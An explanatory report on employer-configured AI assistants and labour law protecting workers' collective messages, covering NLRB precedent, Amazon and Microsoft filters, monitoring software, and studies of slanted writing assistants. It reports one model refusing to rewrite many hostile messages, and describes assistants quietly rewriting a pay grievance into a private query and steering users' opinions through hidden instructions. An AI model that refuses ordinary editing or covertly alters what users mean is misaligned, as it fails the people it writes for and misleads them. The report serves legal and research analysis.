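# Employer-configured AI assistants and workers' protected collective communications

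## What do these tools do, and which messages does the law protect?

Many employers now give their staff AI assistants that draft, rewrite and summarise text and answer questions inside email, chat and other workplace tools. These assistants run on a language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to produce text. An employer that buys one usually gets a control panel, where it writes standing instructions, lists blocked terms, sets up alerts, and chooses how long the software keeps what staff have typed and who may read it. These choices make up the assistant's configuration.

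Workers use the same channels to compare pay, complain together and sometimes organise a union. Law in the United States and Europe protects much of this talk from employer interference, but legislators and judges designed that protection with human conduct in mind, such as a foreman forbidding a conversation or a manager listening in. An assistant can stop, reword, record or answer a worker's message without any manager watching, because of a setting somebody chose months earlier. As of December 2026, the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the main American labour statute, appears not to have decided any case about a language-model assistant. Applying American law to these tools therefore means arguing by analogy from older disputes over policies, email and surveillance.

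### The path of a message

When an employee types a rough message into the assistant in the company's chat tool, a fair amount happens in the second or two before a draft appears.

The software first combines what the employee typed with other text. The vendor's instructions usually come at the top, followed by the employer's standing instructions, such as "write in a friendly, professional tone" or "refer questions about benefits to the HR portal". The software may also add her name and job title, earlier messages in the thread, or pages from the staff handbook. The model receives all of this as one long text, but the employee normally sees only the part she typed.

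The model then generates a draft. The vendor has most of the control at this step, because the vendor, or the company that licenses the model to it, trained the model. The employer can often choose among several models and steer the chosen one through the standing instructions, but only loosely. The same instruction can produce different drafts on different days, and an instruction about tone can change the substance.

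A filter blocks, holds or flags a message because of its content. It may check what the employee typed, the model's draft, or the finished message as it is sent. The simplest filters match a list of terms, so one that lists "wages" catches the word in a payroll memo as well as in a grievance. Others use a second model that sorts text into categories such as harassment or leaks of confidential data. Vendors generally supply the categories and keep a few of them permanently on, while the employer switches the rest on or off, adds its own terms and decides what happens when a message matches.

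The software also keeps a prompt log, a stored record of what the employee typed and what the assistant answered. The employer usually decides how long to keep the log, within limits set by the vendor, and their contract determines whether the vendor keeps copies too. An email archive holds what people sent, but a prompt log can also hold an angry first draft that the employee decided not to send.

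Only at the end does a human being other than the employee need to come in. An administrator may search the log by name, date or word, or may receive an automatic alert when a message matches some pattern. The employer alone decides who has that access. (Products vary, and a company that builds its own assistant on a rented model also writes the whole set of instructions and may keep the logs on its own servers.)

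### One message, four settings

Suppose an employee at a private, non-union American company uses her employer's AI assistant to draft a message to her colleagues: "Night shift gets a dollar less. Who will raise it with HR together?" The employer could have configured the assistant in any of four ways.

- Setting A blocks the message. Her colleagues never see it, and she may or may not get a notice that the text breaches company policy.
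- Setting B rewrites it as a private query to HR, something like "Could you help me understand how my hourly rate is set?"
- Setting C lets the message through unchanged, logs it and alerts HR.
- Setting D matters when she goes on to ask the assistant whether a union could help. The assistant answers questions about unions with text that the employer wrote.

None of these settings requires a hostile employer. Setting A could come from a term list meant to stop leaks of payroll data, and setting C from an alert meant to catch harassment. Setting B could follow from an instruction to keep internal messages constructive and send pay questions to HR, though a model trained to write courteous office prose might do the same without any instruction. The text in setting D may be a page that the legal department supplied years ago for the intranet. But an employer could also choose any of the four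 to keep the night shift quiet, and the employee could not tell the difference from what she sees on her screen.

The rewriting in setting B is probably the hardest to notice. A worker whose message bounces knows something stopped it, but a worker who accepts a smoother draft may believe she has said what she meant.

### Concerted activity under Section 7

In the United States, the protection comes from the *National Labor Relations Act* of 1935. Section 7 gives employees the right to organise, join unions and bargain through representatives they choose. It also gives them the right to engage in "other concerted activities" for bargaining or for "mutual aid or protection", and the right to refrain from these activities. Section 8(a)(1) makes it an unfair labour practice for employers to "interfere with, restrain, or coerce" workers who use those rights.

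The word "other" extends the protection well beyond unions. The NLRB says in *Employee Rights* that employees may join together to improve wages and working conditions "with or without a union", so the night shift has the same protection even though the company has no union.

The NLRB's *Interfering with employee rights (Section 7 & 8(a)(1))* defines "protected" and "concerted" separately. Activity is concerted when an employee acts with other employees or on their authority, and not solely by and for herself. It is protected when it concerns employees' interests as employees. One person's activity can be concerted if she is trying to start, bring about or prepare group action, or if she takes a group's complaint to management. An employee can lose the protection through misconduct.

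The night-shift message easily fits this definition because it concerns pay and asks colleagues to act together. It would fit even if nobody replied, since an attempt to start group action is enough.

The rewrite in Setting B keeps the topic of the worker's message but drops the appeal to her colleagues, the feature that brought it under the statute. "Could you help me understand how my hourly rate is set?" is one worker's question about her own pay, and by the NLRB's definition an employee who acts solely on her own behalf is not engaged in concerted activity. Her first attempt may still count as concerted activity, since she set out to rally her colleagues, but the only record of it may be in a prompt log that the employer controls.

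It is less clear whether the words she typed to the assistant are protected before any colleague has seen them. The NLRB's definition includes preparation for group action, which favours the employee. An employer might answer that she has only written to a piece of software and so has not yet acted with anybody. The employee seems to have the better argument, given how people prepare things on a computer, but no ruling settles the question.

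Lawyers would have to reason from older disputes, such as two described in the NLRB's *Protected Concerted Activity*. In one, workers met their plant manager about their compensation. A month later the employer learned that they were planning another work stoppage, called in three employees separately and dismissed them. An alert under setting C would give an employer the same kind of advance knowledge. In the other, an employer made staff sign a social media policy that restricted discussion of their terms of employment, and it fired a worker who had raised concerns about the policy with co-workers and refused to sign. The NLRB's regional office found both the policy and the dismissal unlawful, and the employer settled. This second case is perhaps the closest to setting A, though the employer used a written policy instead of a filter.

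The NLRB's guidance on interference also lists things an employer may not do, and several correspond to the settings. An employer may not forbid talk about the union during working time while allowing talk on other subjects unrelated to work, as a filter in setting A would if it blocked union messages but passed messages about football. It may not spy on union activity, meaning do something out of the ordinary to observe it, or create the impression of spying. Setting C raises that problem. It may not threaten employees over a union, promise them benefits for rejecting one, or convey that choosing one would be futile, so the lawfulness of setting D depends heavily on the wording of the employer's text. It also may not maintain work rules that reasonably tend to inhibit employees from using their rights, a test that Board majorities have rewritten more than once. Nothing on the list resembles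 the rewriting in setting B, so a challenge to that setting would have to rest on the general ban on interference.

Courts judge interference by whether the employer's conduct reasonably tends to restrain or coerce employees, regardless of its actual effect. An employer therefore could not defend the block in setting A by pointing out that the employee walked across the floor and asked her question out loud.

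### Who falls outside the Act

Many people who type into company assistants have no rights under Section 7. The U.S. Congress excluded supervisors, independent contractors, farm labourers, domestic workers in private homes and anyone employed by a parent or spouse. It also excluded some employers: the federal government, the states and their subdivisions, the Federal Reserve Banks, and the railways and airlines covered by the Railway Labor Act. A nurse at a city hospital who wrote the night-shift message would have to look to state law for protection.

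Whether someone is excluded as a supervisor depends on their authority, not their job title. A supervisor has the authority to hire, transfer, discipline, assign or responsibly direct other employees, or to effectively recommend such actions, using independent judgment. Merely routine or clerical authority does not count. A "night lead" is probably still an employee under the Act if they only read out someone else's rota, but probably not if they decide on the merits who works which shift. A self-employed courier falls outside the Act, but a temp on an agency's payroll is an employee, and the Act's definition of "employee" is not limited to the employees of a particular employer.

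This complicates configuring an assistant, because one set of rules often applies to everyone with an account. Blocking a sentence could be lawful when a shift manager types it but an unfair labour practice when someone that manager supervises types the same sentence.

### The Board and the General Counsel

The NLRB's authority is divided between the members of the Board and the General Counsel, and the difference matters when either makes an announcement about workplace technology. The members of the Board decide cases and set precedent. The General Counsel runs the regional offices and, under Section 3(d) of the Act, has final authority over investigating charges and issuing complaints. An employee who believed that setting A had unlawfully blocked her message would file a charge with a regional office. If the General Counsel's staff found merit in the charge and issued a complaint, the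 case would go to an administrative judge, then to the Board, and possibly to a federal appeals court. If the staff declined to issue a complaint, she would have no other way to get the case before the Board.

The Act provides for five Board members with staggered five-year terms, and at least three must be in office for the Board to decide anything. For most of 2025 it had fewer than three. In *US Senate confirms Trump nominees for labor board, cementing Republican control*, Wiessner (2026) reported for Reuters that President Trump's dismissal of the Democratic member Gwynne Wilcox left the Board without a quorum and hundreds of cases undecided for nearly a year. A judge briefly reinstated Wilcox before an appeals court intervened. According to the NLRB's table of its members since 1935, the Democrat David Prouty was the only member from late August 2025. The Board regained its quorum on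 7 January 2026, the date of the NLRB's *James Murphy and Scott Mayer Sworn in as Board Members* (2026).

Murphy and Mayer, both Republicans, already outnumbered Prouty, a Democrat. By tradition, though, the Board overrules a precedent only with three votes, and Wiessner reported that both Republicans had told the Senate they would keep to that practice. James Macy, a lawyer who had represented employers for four decades, became the third Republican when he took office on 17 August 2026 (NLRB, *James R. Macy Sworn in as Board Member*, 2026). Prouty began a second term the same month, so the Board has three Republicans, one Democrat and an empty seat. Jackson Lewis (2026), a law firm that advises employers, expects the Republican majority to last until at least 16 December 2027.

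The Act still allows the president to remove a member only for neglect of duty or malfeasance, but that limit now has little practical force. In June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission and overturned the 1935 precedent that had allowed Congress to shield such officials. On 19 October it declined to hear Wilcox's own appeal (Kruzel, 2026, *US Supreme Court will not review Trump's firing of labor board member*). Any rule the Board makes about AI assistants may therefore last no longer than the administration in which it was made. Amazon, SpaceX and others are also arguing in court that the agency's in-house process for deciding cases is unconstitutional.

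On 23 September 2026 the new majority overturned, mostly on procedural grounds, a 2023 decision about employees who commit misconduct during protected activity, according to Littler's *NLRB Returns to Mixed-Motive Standard for Punishment of Employee Misconduct* (2026). Nutter's *NLRB Reinstates General Motors Standard for Misconduct During Protected Activity* (2026) sets out the test that now applies. The General Counsel must show that the employee engaged in protected activity, that the employer knew of it, and that the employer had animus against it. The employer can still win by proving that it would have imposed the same discipline anyway. If the night-shift message had included an insult aimed at the HR director, this test would govern the worker's dismissal. The log in setting C would help the General Counsel by proving that the employer knew of the activity, and help the employer by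 preserving the insult.

Crystal Carey, General Counsel since January 2026, would like the Board to go further. Her memorandum of 26 August, *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities* (Carey, 2026), names the precedents she has asked or intends to ask the Board to revisit. They include *Stericycle*, the 2023 decision that set the current test for work rules, and *Miller Plastic*, also from 2023, under which the Board considers all the circumstances when deciding whether one employee's complaint counts as concerted. A narrower test for concerted activity would hurt a worker who grumbles alone within earshot of colleagues far more than the worker who wrote the night-shift message, which explicitly asks for joint action. For now, regional offices must keep applying the existing decisions, and Jackson Lewis advises employers to keep following them.

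Carey does, however, control which cases go forward. In a separate memorandum, she told regional offices to scale back cases that attack a work rule solely because it might chill protected talk (Teachout, March 2026, *NLRB Memo Signals Shift in Workplace Rule Enforcement*). An employer whose filter could block the night-shift message but has never blocked anything like it now runs a smaller risk of prosecution than before, although no Board decision on the point has changed.

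Guidance of this kind can change when a new General Counsel takes over. In October 2022, General Counsel Jennifer Abruzzo warned employers that monitoring software and artificial intelligence could interfere with Section 7 rights even if the employer did not intend it, according to an article published at the time by SHRM, an association of personnel managers. William Cowen, her acting successor, rescinded her guidance on electronic monitoring in 2025.

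### The European starting point

European law addresses the same problem through several instruments. Article 11 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees freedom of association, including the right to form and join trade unions. It also covers public employees, though states may restrict the rights of soldiers, police and administrative officials. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation governs what an employer may do with personal data, such as a prompt log, and gives special protection to data that reveal trade union membership. In many countries the staff also elect a works council, which may have a right to information, consultation or consent before the employer introduces such a tool. A European lawyer considering the night-shift message would thus tend to ask what data the employer collects, on what legal ground, and whether the staff's representatives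 had a say, while an American lawyer would first ask whether the employer interfered with workers acting together.

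## Do such tools change what workers say to each other?

The four settings in the night-shift example are hypothetical, but large employers have planned or switched on tools much like two of them, the block and the alert. The best-documented cases involve lists of terms or programs that sort messages into categories, rather than assistants that write. The evidence on the other two settings, the rewrite and the employer-written answer, comes from experiments, nearly all of them outside workplaces.

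### Planned: Facebook and Amazon

In June 2020 Facebook showed its staff new features for Workplace, a chat and intranet product it sold to other companies. One let employers' administrators remove and block topics trending among employees. The presentation gave "unionize" as an example of a topic an employer might want to block, according to The Intercept (2020), which listed Walmart and Starbucks among the product's customers. Facebook employees protested in a flurry of posts, and the company took the presentation down the next day. A product manager apologised for the example, and a spokesperson said that the feature was in early development and that Facebook had dropped its plans to release it for the time being. Later that month a congressional letter, published by the Office of Representative Debbie Dingell (2020), raised the question of whether Facebook had used such controls on its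 own workforce.

In November 2021, senior Amazon executives met to discuss an internal social media programme in which employees would praise one another in posts called "Shout-Outs" and collect virtual stars and badges. The Intercept's *Leaked* (April 2022), the main account, draws on internal documents and a source with direct knowledge of the meeting. Dave Clark, who ran Amazon's consumer business, said the main goal was to reduce staff turnover by making workers happier and more productive. But the executives worried about "the dark side of social media", and Clark suggested that the app should connect people one to one, as a dating app does, instead of giving them a forum. That suggestion might have mattered more than any list of banned words, since without a forum a worker could not use the app to address the whole night shift.

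After the meeting, Amazon's planners drew up an "auto bad word monitor", which would flag and block any post containing a listed term. Besides slurs and swear words, the list had 42 entries. Many are common in labour disputes, including "union", "grievance", "pay raise", "compensation", "living wage", "petition", "representation" and "committee". The list also included "unfair", "concerned", "This is concerning", "TOT" (short for "time off task", Amazon's measure of idle time) and "restrooms", presumably because of reports that Amazon workers had urinated in bottles to meet their quotas. Managers could also suppress any post they found inappropriate.

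The planners' stated concern was that free text risked posts that would "generate negative sentiments", and they wrote that they wanted to "lean towards being restrictive". The passages The Intercept quoted from the documents do not give preventing organising as the aim. The list may have come only from a wish to keep a feed of compliments cheerful.

Amazon's spokesperson, Barbara Agrait, replied that the company had not approved the programme and might change it substantially or never launch it. If it did launch, she said, Amazon had no plans to screen many of the listed words, only ones that were "offensive or harassing". She gave Fortune the same statement (Mount, 2022, *No ‘union,’ ‘living wage,’ or ‘restrooms’*). She did not deny in either statement that the list existed, though Fox Business' *Amazon considered creating app for its workers and blocking words like 'union'* called it preliminary,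 and The Intercept revised its headline to clarify that the app was only planned. The story broke days after workers at a Staten Island warehouse voted to form Amazon's first union in the United States.

On 1 June 2022 Senators Elizabeth Warren, Bernie Sanders and Cory Booker and Representatives Cori Bush and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez wrote to Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2022). They argued that the filter could have an unlawful chilling effect, and that an employer may not suppress talk about unions on a platform it opens to other subjects. Whether a word list is lawful depends largely on the Board's test for work rules. The legislators also cited a separate statute that requires employers to report to the Labor Department what they spend on interfering with workers' Section 7 rights. Amazon had reported nothing for the app. They asked Amazon to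 answer nine questions by 16 June, including which terms it had banned or considered banning and why, whether its other chat systems blocked words, and whether it searched staff messages for organising or grievances.

The Intercept's article on the letter, *Democrats Press Amazon on Legality of Worker Chat App*, quoted only one response from Amazon, its statement from April. There seems to be no public record that Amazon answered the questions or launched the app, so the case is evidence of what a large employer was prepared to consider, but not of how workers would have reacted.

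The night-shift message would have passed because it contains none of the 42 entries, but a post thanking a colleague for her work on the safety committee would not. Word lists are also easy to dodge once people know about them. A filter that sorts messages by meaning would probably be harder to dodge.

### Deployed: Microsoft and Aware

In May 2025 Microsoft employees noticed that emails containing "Palestine", "Gaza", "apartheid" or "genocide" were arriving hours late or not at all. Staff had been protesting against the company's contracts with the Israeli military, and in April two of them had each emailed thousands of colleagues. By sending one another test messages, employees found that "Palestinian" and deliberate misspellings went through. Microsoft confirmed the measure to The Intercept (2025). Its spokesperson said that emailing large numbers of employees about subjects unrelated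 to work was not appropriate, and that the company was trying to reduce political emails to people who had not opted in to them. Fortune also covered the block in *Microsoft is reducing 'politically focused emails'* (Nolan 2025).

Microsoft justified the filter by the size of the mailings, but The Intercept reported that it held back all emails mentioning Palestine, including those not sent to large numbers of people. Although the protest was about the company's customers rather than pay, the case shows that a large employer can impose such a block within days of a dispute flaring up, without announcing it, and that staff may discover it only by testing which emails get through.

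Alerts are more common in practice, and companies sell them as a product. *How Walmart, Delta, Chevron and Starbucks are using AI* (Field, CNBC, 2024) describes Aware, an American start-up whose software reads staff messages in Slack, Microsoft Teams and similar tools. Aware named Walmart, Delta, T-Mobile, Chevron, Starbucks, Nestlé and AstraZeneca as clients. Delta told CNBC it used both of Aware's main tools, and AstraZeneca said it used one of them and did not monitor sentiment. The other five did not respond. Aware said it had stored about 6.5 billion messages from more than 3 million employees. It used some of these messages to train its models.

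The two tools raise different worries. The analytics tool scores the mood of groups and, according to the chief executive, Jeff Schumann, cannot flag individuals by name. He said, for example, that a client might learn that workers over 40 in one part of the country disliked a policy change because of its cost. Even without names, such a report might alert an employer to a shared grievance before the workers who share it have organised. The second tool, eDiscovery, can identify an employee to HR when their message breaks a policy that the client has defined. These policies usually cover violence, bullying and harassment, but clients can also flag particular phrases. CNBC did not report that any client had done so for union talk. Schumann stressed that the software does not make disciplinary decisions.

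Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute at New York University, told CNBC that using AI to decide what counts as risky behaviour has "a chilling effect on what people are saying in the workplace". This was an expert's judgment about such software in general, and nobody in the report had measured what employees of Aware's clients stopped writing. Workers have some reason to be cautious. The Intercept's Facebook story quoted a figure of about 100 charges that the NLRB received between June 2009 and April 2011 from employees who said their employers had fired or disciplined them over online posts. But those charges came from people who did post, and a chilling effect is very hard to count from outside because it consists of messages that nobody sent. Abandoned drafts in the prompt logs might hold traces of it, but employers have little reason to open those logs to researchers.

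### Assistants that lean one way

Researchers have also run experiments that change what an assistant suggests and observe what people write. The participants were mostly strangers, paid to write about public issues. None of these experiments studied employees using an assistant that their own employer had configured, and none counted messages to co-workers, petition signatures or votes for a union. They apply to the workplace only by analogy, and the analogy is closer in some respects than in others.

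The evidence is quite good in the early experiment by Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 American adults to answer a post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others saw suggested text whenever they paused and could accept it with a key press. The suggestions came from GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. The researchers slanted the model by inserting a line, hidden from participants, that asked it to explain why social media is good for society, or why it is bad. A second hidden line, placed just before the latest sentence, kept the model arguing its assigned side when a participant argued the other. An employer's standing instructions reach a model in the same way.

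People whose writing assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue that social media is good, and an assistant critical of social media had an equally large effect in the other direction. Laziness explains only part of this. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and the effect remained, though smaller, among those who spent four to six minutes writing five sentences. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided group. Only 10% of people who agreed with their assistant's view thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed.

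The change in belief was small, around a fifth of a standard deviation, and the researchers measured it within minutes. They had also chosen a strong slant and a topic on which few people have entrenched views. Autocomplete is unlikely to change the mind of an employee who knows that her shift earns a dollar less. It may have more influence on whether she thinks a union would help, since many workers have never had to form an opinion on that. In setting D, the assistant answers that question with the employer's own text.

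Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, studied how the influence works. They analysed 1,291 writing sessions with a slanted assistant and interviewed 19 writers while replaying their sessions. Many writers had not finished thinking of their own points when a suggestion appeared, so they judged the suggestion and then elaborated on it. Subjects the assistant raised were more likely to turn up in the finished essay, even after the researchers allowed for text the writer had accepted directly. The writers felt in full control because they could always edit the result. The paper shares three authors and its essay question with the 2023 experiment, so it is more useful as evidence about the mechanism than as independent confirmation. If the mechanism holds at work, an employer whose assistant suggests the HR portal but never suggests asking a colleague could affect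 what staff raise with each other without blocking anything.

### Softer complaints

The slant in those experiments was deliberate, but the rewriting in setting B need not be deliberately slanted. Several studies from 2026 examined how assistants change a message when nobody has asked them to take a side.

Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, had four small open models rewrite 33,841 short texts, most of them tweets, online comments and requests that people had already rated for qualities such as hostility and politeness. The basic prompt asked the model to polish the message before it was sent and keep its meaning, as an office worker might. They then tested how well programs trained on the human ratings could still rank the messages. For every tenth of a message that the model changed, the programs lost 9.7% of their ability to rank messages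 by hostility and 7.8% for politeness, but less than 1% for topic or for whether the sentiment was positive or negative. In one example, "some drunk moron will start another one soon" became "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs", which keeps the subject but removes the anger and the person to blame.

Most of that loss was permanent. When Chen and Chen retrained the hostility reader on polished text, it recovered only 39% of the loss, because polishing had made messages with very different levels of hostility nearly identical. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, also declined to rewrite 7.5% of the messages in the hostility set, almost all of them among the most hostile. The effect varied greatly by model. Qwen3-14B changed only a tenth of the words and kept nearly all of the signals, so a better or more restrained assistant may do much less damage than these figures suggest.

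A tool can remove hostility from a message without removing the grievance, and losing an insult may even protect the worker from discipline. The worry is that colleagues and managers judge how serious a complaint is partly by how angry it sounds, so a polished complaint about a dangerous machine may read much like a polished complaint about the coffee. Editing can also remove content. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that AI edits to essays on self-driving cars tended to recast critical arguments in more positive terms, and in one example the model removed any mention of the cars' drawbacks.

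*Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (Nguyen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in office email. It uses a game in which players act as HR officers and write emails to settle awkward situations. Across more than 600 emails, the models wrote in a formal, empathetic style, while people's styles varied much more. When a model rewrote a person's email, it moved it towards that same style, and it changed curt and casual emails most. Because the players wrote as HR officers, the study does not show how a model would change a worker's complaint. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which judged the game, passed 23.5% of the emails that people wrote alone, and in most cases a model's rewrite improved on the person's version. If employers start using AI to sort incoming complaints, staff will have a reason to let an assistant rewrite theirs.

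In the largest of these studies, *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political questions and then edited an AI version until it reflected their opinion. The three assistants were versions of Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek from mid-2025. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing which ones involved AI. With AI, the writers came across as friendlier and less angry, by about four points each on a 100-point scale, and nearly ten points more optimistic. They also seemed more confident and more extreme in their views. If that carries over to the workplace, an AI draft about the night-shift rate might sound both calmer and firmer than the worker's original.

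Writers edited the AI paragraph only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases, although many objected in principle to AI altering how their opinions or emotions came across. In a follow-up with 669 writers, pop-up warnings about these effects did not reliably change how often people edited or which version they chose. A short instruction telling the model to preserve the writer's position did not reliably help either. Both results suggest that an on-screen notice or an extra line in the configuration may not be enough for an employer to deal with setting B.

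Readers, though, trusted the writers of AI-assisted text with more of their stake in a game with real money, and among 7,996 readers the text shifted opinions by about 1.4 points more than unaided writing did. Perceived confidence rose most for the writers who had seemed least confident on their own, by about 18 points for the bottom tenth compared with fewer than three at the top. Röttger and colleagues studied political opinions, not pay, but an assistant could make it easier for a night-shift worker who writes hesitantly, or in a second language, to persuade coworkers.

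## May workers organise over the employer's own systems?

Even if an assistant helps the night-shift worker make her case, she may have no right to send it over her employer's systems. The Board denied American workers that right in 2007, granted it in 2014 and took it away in 2019. In October 2026 it applied the 2019 rule to a Tesla factory. These cases all concerned email and other ordinary office technology, not AI assistants.

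### Five years of a right to work email

Purple Communications ran 16 call centres where sign-language interpreters relayed telephone calls between deaf and hearing people. Each interpreter had a company email account and used it every working day, but the handbook limited email to business use and banned "uninvited email of a personal nature". In autumn 2012 the Communications Workers of America, a union, asked the NLRB to hold elections at the call centres. It later challenged the results at two of them, arguing in part that the email policy had interfered with the interpreters' free choice.

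In *Purple Communications, Inc* (2014), three of the five NLRB members held that employees who already have work email are presumed to have the right to use it, outside working time, to discuss unions, pay and conditions. An employer could ban this use only by showing that special circumstances made the ban necessary to maintain production or discipline. Otherwise, it could still impose narrower controls if it needed them for the same purposes and enforced them consistently.

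The majority borrowed this structure from *Republic Aviation*, a 1945 Supreme Court decision approving a presumption that employers may not stop staff from speaking in favour of a union on the premises in their own time. The majority argued that email had become a "natural gathering place" much like a staff cafeteria. It cited a 2004 survey in which about 86% of employees sent or received personal email at work, and it thought union messages would add almost nothing to an employer's costs.

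The two dissenters replied that workers could use text messages, personal email and social media. The majority answered that workers on different shifts or sites may not know each other or have any practical way to find each other's private addresses. For example, a night-shift worker who wants the day shift's support would have this problem if the staff directory listed work email addresses but no phone numbers.

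The ruling was narrower than its reputation suggests. It did not require employers to give anyone an email account, gave outside organisers no access, and covered no electronic system other than email. Even while it was in force, a worker could not have relied on it directly for a right to use a chat tool, let alone an AI assistant.

### Caesars and the argument from property

In *Caesars Entertainment d/b/a Rio All-Suites Hotel and Casino* (2019), the NLRB overruled *Purple Communications* and held that an employer may restrict non-business use of its "IT resources" as long as it does not discriminate and employees have another reasonable means of communicating with each other. The case concerned a Las Vegas hotel and casino whose handbook barred employees from using its computers to send "non-business information" or to solicit for "advancement of personal views". Three Republican members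 found these rules lawful, and Lauren McFerran, the only Democrat, dissented.

The majority began with the employer's ownership of the email system. Earlier Boards had found no right to use an employer's televisions, notice boards, photocopiers, telephones or public-address system for organising, and the majority treated email the same way. It read *Republic Aviation* as a decision about face-to-face conversation, where everybody can see who is on a break. But a worker may write an email during her break that a colleague opens when he is supposed to be working.

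The 2019 majority also held that an employer's property rights must give way only as far as workers need them to, and that most workers do not need the employer's email. The Rio's staff shared a cafeteria and break rooms. About 81% of American adults owned a smartphone, and only 3.4% of the workforce worked from home at least half the time. Both majorities took their remote-work figures from Global Workplace Analytics, but the 2014 majority stressed that the number of remote workers had grown by nearly 80% in seven years, while the 2019 majority stressed how few there still were.

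McFerran's main objection was that the employer should have to show harm to production or discipline to outweigh the workers' rights, and that owning the email system was not enough. She reasoned that an employee with a company account is not trespassing on the system. She read the Supreme Court's cases to mean that once employees are lawfully on the premises, it does not matter whether they have other ways to communicate. She also cited decisions that let workers put union stickers on the employer's hard hats. The majority replied that, by her reasoning, staff could print thousands of union flyers on an idle photocopier during their breaks.

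The property dispute is hard to settle because the Act doesn't mention email and each side had precedents to cite. The practical dispute is easier to judge. The majority's view that workers can talk to each other in person was plausible for a casino with a cafeteria. But McFerran pointed out that many workplaces have no such room or have shifts that never overlap, and that a worker can email a colleague knowing only their name. Three months after the decision, the pandemic sent much of the office workforce home, so the 3.4% figure is a poor guide to 2026.

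The decision has nevertheless lasted. The Democratic majority of the Biden years did not overrule it, and in September 2024, while McFerran was chair, the Board followed it in a case about Pro Residential Services, an Arizona employer. The Board considered itself bound by *Caesars* to dismiss claims against rules that banned personal use of the employer's equipment and information technology (NLRB, 2024), and it declined to apply the stricter *Stericycle* test to them.

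*Caesars* does not bind the states, which regulate labour relations for their own public employees. According to a footnote in *Caesars*, California's Public Employment Relations Board adopted the *Purple Communications* rule in 2018. A clerk at a Californian community college may therefore have had a right to organise by work email that a casino clerk in Las Vegas lacked.

### Tesla in Buffalo

In February 2023 some workers at Tesla's plant in Buffalo, New York, announced a campaign to join the union Workers United. The union said that the next day Tesla fired a group of employees who worked on Autopilot, its driver-assistance software. Tesla said the dismissals resulted from performance reviews. The case about Tesla's technology rule began with a charge that the NLRB received on 17 February, according to its docket for *Tesla, Inc*.

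That November, a regional director dismissed the claims about the firings, and the union said it would appeal to the General Counsel's office, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. labor board dismisses claim Tesla fired dozens in retaliation* (2023). But Insurance Journal (2023) reported that the region found merit in two other claims, that Tesla maintained an unlawful rule on acceptable use of technology at work and that it had invited workers to bring it their grievances in order to weaken support for the union.

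On 4 October 2024 an administrative judge found Tesla's technology rules lawful, as Banks (2024) reported in *Tesla's Workplace Tech Rules Are Lawful, NLRB Judge Says*. On 1 November the General Counsel's lawyers filed exceptions, the formal objections that take a judge's decision to the Board. Jennifer Abruzzo, still General Counsel, wanted the Board to reconsider *Caesars*. Tesla answered in December and filed cross-exceptions.

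After the administration changed, the General Counsel's office, by then under William Cowen, withdrew its exceptions on 9 September 2025. The Board still lacked a quorum that autumn and did not decide the case until 28 October 2026. Law360's *NLRB Backs Tesla In Workplace Tech Rule Row* reported that the Board applied the 2019 precedent and found that Tesla had not broken the law by maintaining the rule. The docket contains no explanation of why the Board ruled after the government had dropped its objections, but Tesla's cross-exceptions may have kept the case open.

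Tesla's win shows that the present Board will apply *Caesars* at a plant where workers were organising. It shows less about whether the 2019 reasoning is sound, because the government lawyers who wanted to contest it had left the case. A new challenge would need a General Counsel willing to bring it, and the current Board would be unlikely to accept it. After the August confirmations, Law360's *Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift* expected the Board to start rethinking the union-friendly precedents of the Biden years, whereas *Caesars* is an employer-friendly precedent from President Trump's first term.

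### Memes yes, pay no

Under *Caesars*, an employer may prohibit all personal use of its systems. Most employers allow some, and they may not then discriminate against protected communications. In *Register Guard*, the 2007 decision that *Caesars* restored, the Board defined discrimination as the "unequal treatment of equals".

The case arose at an Oregon newspaper that had warned an employee, Suzi Prozanski, over three emails about the union. The Board treated the emails differently, according to *Finds Employee Was Disciplined Because Emails Were Union-Related*, an account by the law firm Ogletree. In one, she gave colleagues what she believed to be a more accurate account of events, and the Board found that warning unlawful because the email resembled the personal chat the newspaper tolerated. In the other two, she asked colleagues to wear green in support of the union and to join its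 entry in a parade. The Board classed these as solicitations and sided with the newspaper, but she eventually won on them too, after a federal appeals court sent the case back.

The definition leaves employers a lot of room. They may not allow solicitation against a union while banning solicitation for one. But they may allow charity appeals and ban all others, let an employee advertise a car but not sell cosmetics, or allow "mere talk" and ban every solicitation, according to the National Law Review's *NLRB: Employers May Restrict Union E-Mails*. McFerran noted in her *Caesars* dissent that the law was much stricter before 2007, when an employer that allowed any non-work notice on its board had to allow union notices as well.

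A charge filed in February 2025 describes conduct that could still break the rule. GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of Hitachi, managed about 1,800 people who rated, labelled and trained Google's AI products. *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* (Eidelson, 2025) reports that one of them, Ricardo Levario, circulated an Alphabet Workers Union survey about pay and conditions. He said the company then introduced a policy for its online "social spaces", deleted posts about working conditions, held a meeting to discourage more of them, and fired him for violating the policy. The union alleged that the policy banned talk about wages but allowed other non-work subjects.

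The union also released a recording in which a manager urged staff to share memes and jokes. The manager said that talk about fairness, money, days off and benefits was "more of a one-on-one thing". An assistant under setting B would give staff the same direction, without a manager having to say it and risk being recorded.

If the union's account is right, the discrimination seems plain, since staff could chat in the same forum about cheerful subjects but not about pay. GlobalLogic, which did not immediately comment, might have argued that it excluded whatever "feels negative" to others and did not single out pay, but the manager's list of unsuitable subjects would have made that argument difficult. The charge was only an allegation, however, and the Board does not appear to have ruled on it.

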